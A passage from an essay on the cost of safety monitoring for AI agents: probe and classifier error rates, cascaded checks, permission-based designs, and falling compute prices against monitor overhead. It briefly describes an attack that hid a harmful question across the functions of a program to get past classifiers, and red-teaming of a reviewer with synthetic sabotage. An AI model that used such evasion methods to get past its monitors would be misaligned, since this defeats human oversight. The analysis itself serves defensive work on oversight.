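| McKenzie and colleagues, best probe | 43% | 1% | 103% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, best language model | 55% | 1% | 104% |

With both stages of auto mode, more than four-fifths of the expensive handling would go to harmless actions, and 17% of the dangerous actions would still get only ordinary handling. Anthropic can tolerate these errors because a false alarm in auto mode usually means only one retry for the agent. Here, a false alarm would cost 99 times as much as the action itself.

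These screens were designed to look for other things, so the percentages are only illustrative. Auto mode looks for actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and the probes also flag conversations about ordinary medical or financial decisions. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test data, which probably makes the probes look better than they would on real traffic. They also made half of the test cases high-stakes, which matters because their combined method sends a language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median. In a balanced set, the median lies between the harmless and dangerous cases, but if only 0.1% are dangerous, it lies in the middle of the harmless ones.

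Running several checks in a row can lower the cost. McKenzie and colleagues suggest letting the probe flag 20–40% of harmless cases, where it catches far more of the serious cases. If the next check costs as much as the action, running it on 20% of traffic adds 20% to the total cost. Sending that 20% straight to handling that costs 100 times as much as the action would add nearly 2,000%.

An attacker can also make a dangerous task look like many safe ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers that scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions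 that reduce accuracy less.

Testing screens against attacks can improve them. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic sabotage and data theft, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, cutting its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which reserves human review, the expensive option, for selected cases.

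Gooen's other suggestion avoids much of the sorting. A company can design its work so that only a few trusted agents have access to anything critical, just as most firms let only a few employees make payments from the company's bank account. The screen is then a list of permissions, and checking it costs almost nothing and doesn't require guessing at anyone's intentions. The redesign takes staff time, and work is delayed whenever an ordinary agent has to make a request. The company also has to monitor what ordinary agents pass to trusted ones, since an ordinary agent could write a harmful script that a trusted one later runs.

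He also expects that if developers charged 100 times as much for a more reliable agent, customers would use it for some of their most important work. That would help prevent accidents that hurt the customer, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because someone seeking help with a weapon would choose the cheaper agent.

### Falling prices and fixed percentages

These dollar costs should fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a hard science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

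Prices fall fastest for new abilities, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than lower computing costs. They consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

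Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce the percentage overhead. If a service costs $10 million a year to run and its monitor costs $2 million, the overhead is 20%. If both become 13 times cheaper, the service costs about $770,000 and the monitor about $154,000, which is still 20%. The percentage falls only if the monitor gets cheaper faster than the model it watches. That could happen if the monitor's task stays the same, such as recognising questions about nerve agents, while the company keeps moving to larger models. It is less likely for a monitor that has to follow the work of the newest agents, because the monitor must improve along with them, and attackers can buy cheaper AI too.

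Falling prices may do little to reduce overhead, as the example of Anthropic's classifiers shows. Between the first generation and the final system, the list price of the guarded Sonnet model stayed the same, while the price of the small Haiku model used for the classifiers rose by 25%. With the old design, the overhead would have risen from 23.7% to about 30%. It fell to a few percent or less because Anthropic stopped running a full classifier on every exchange.

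Human review becomes a larger share of the total cost as computing gets cheaper. In the coding-agent example, engineers' time added 33% to the cost of a session. If computing became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, the session itself would cost 10 cents and the engineers' time would still cost 42 cents, more than four times as much.
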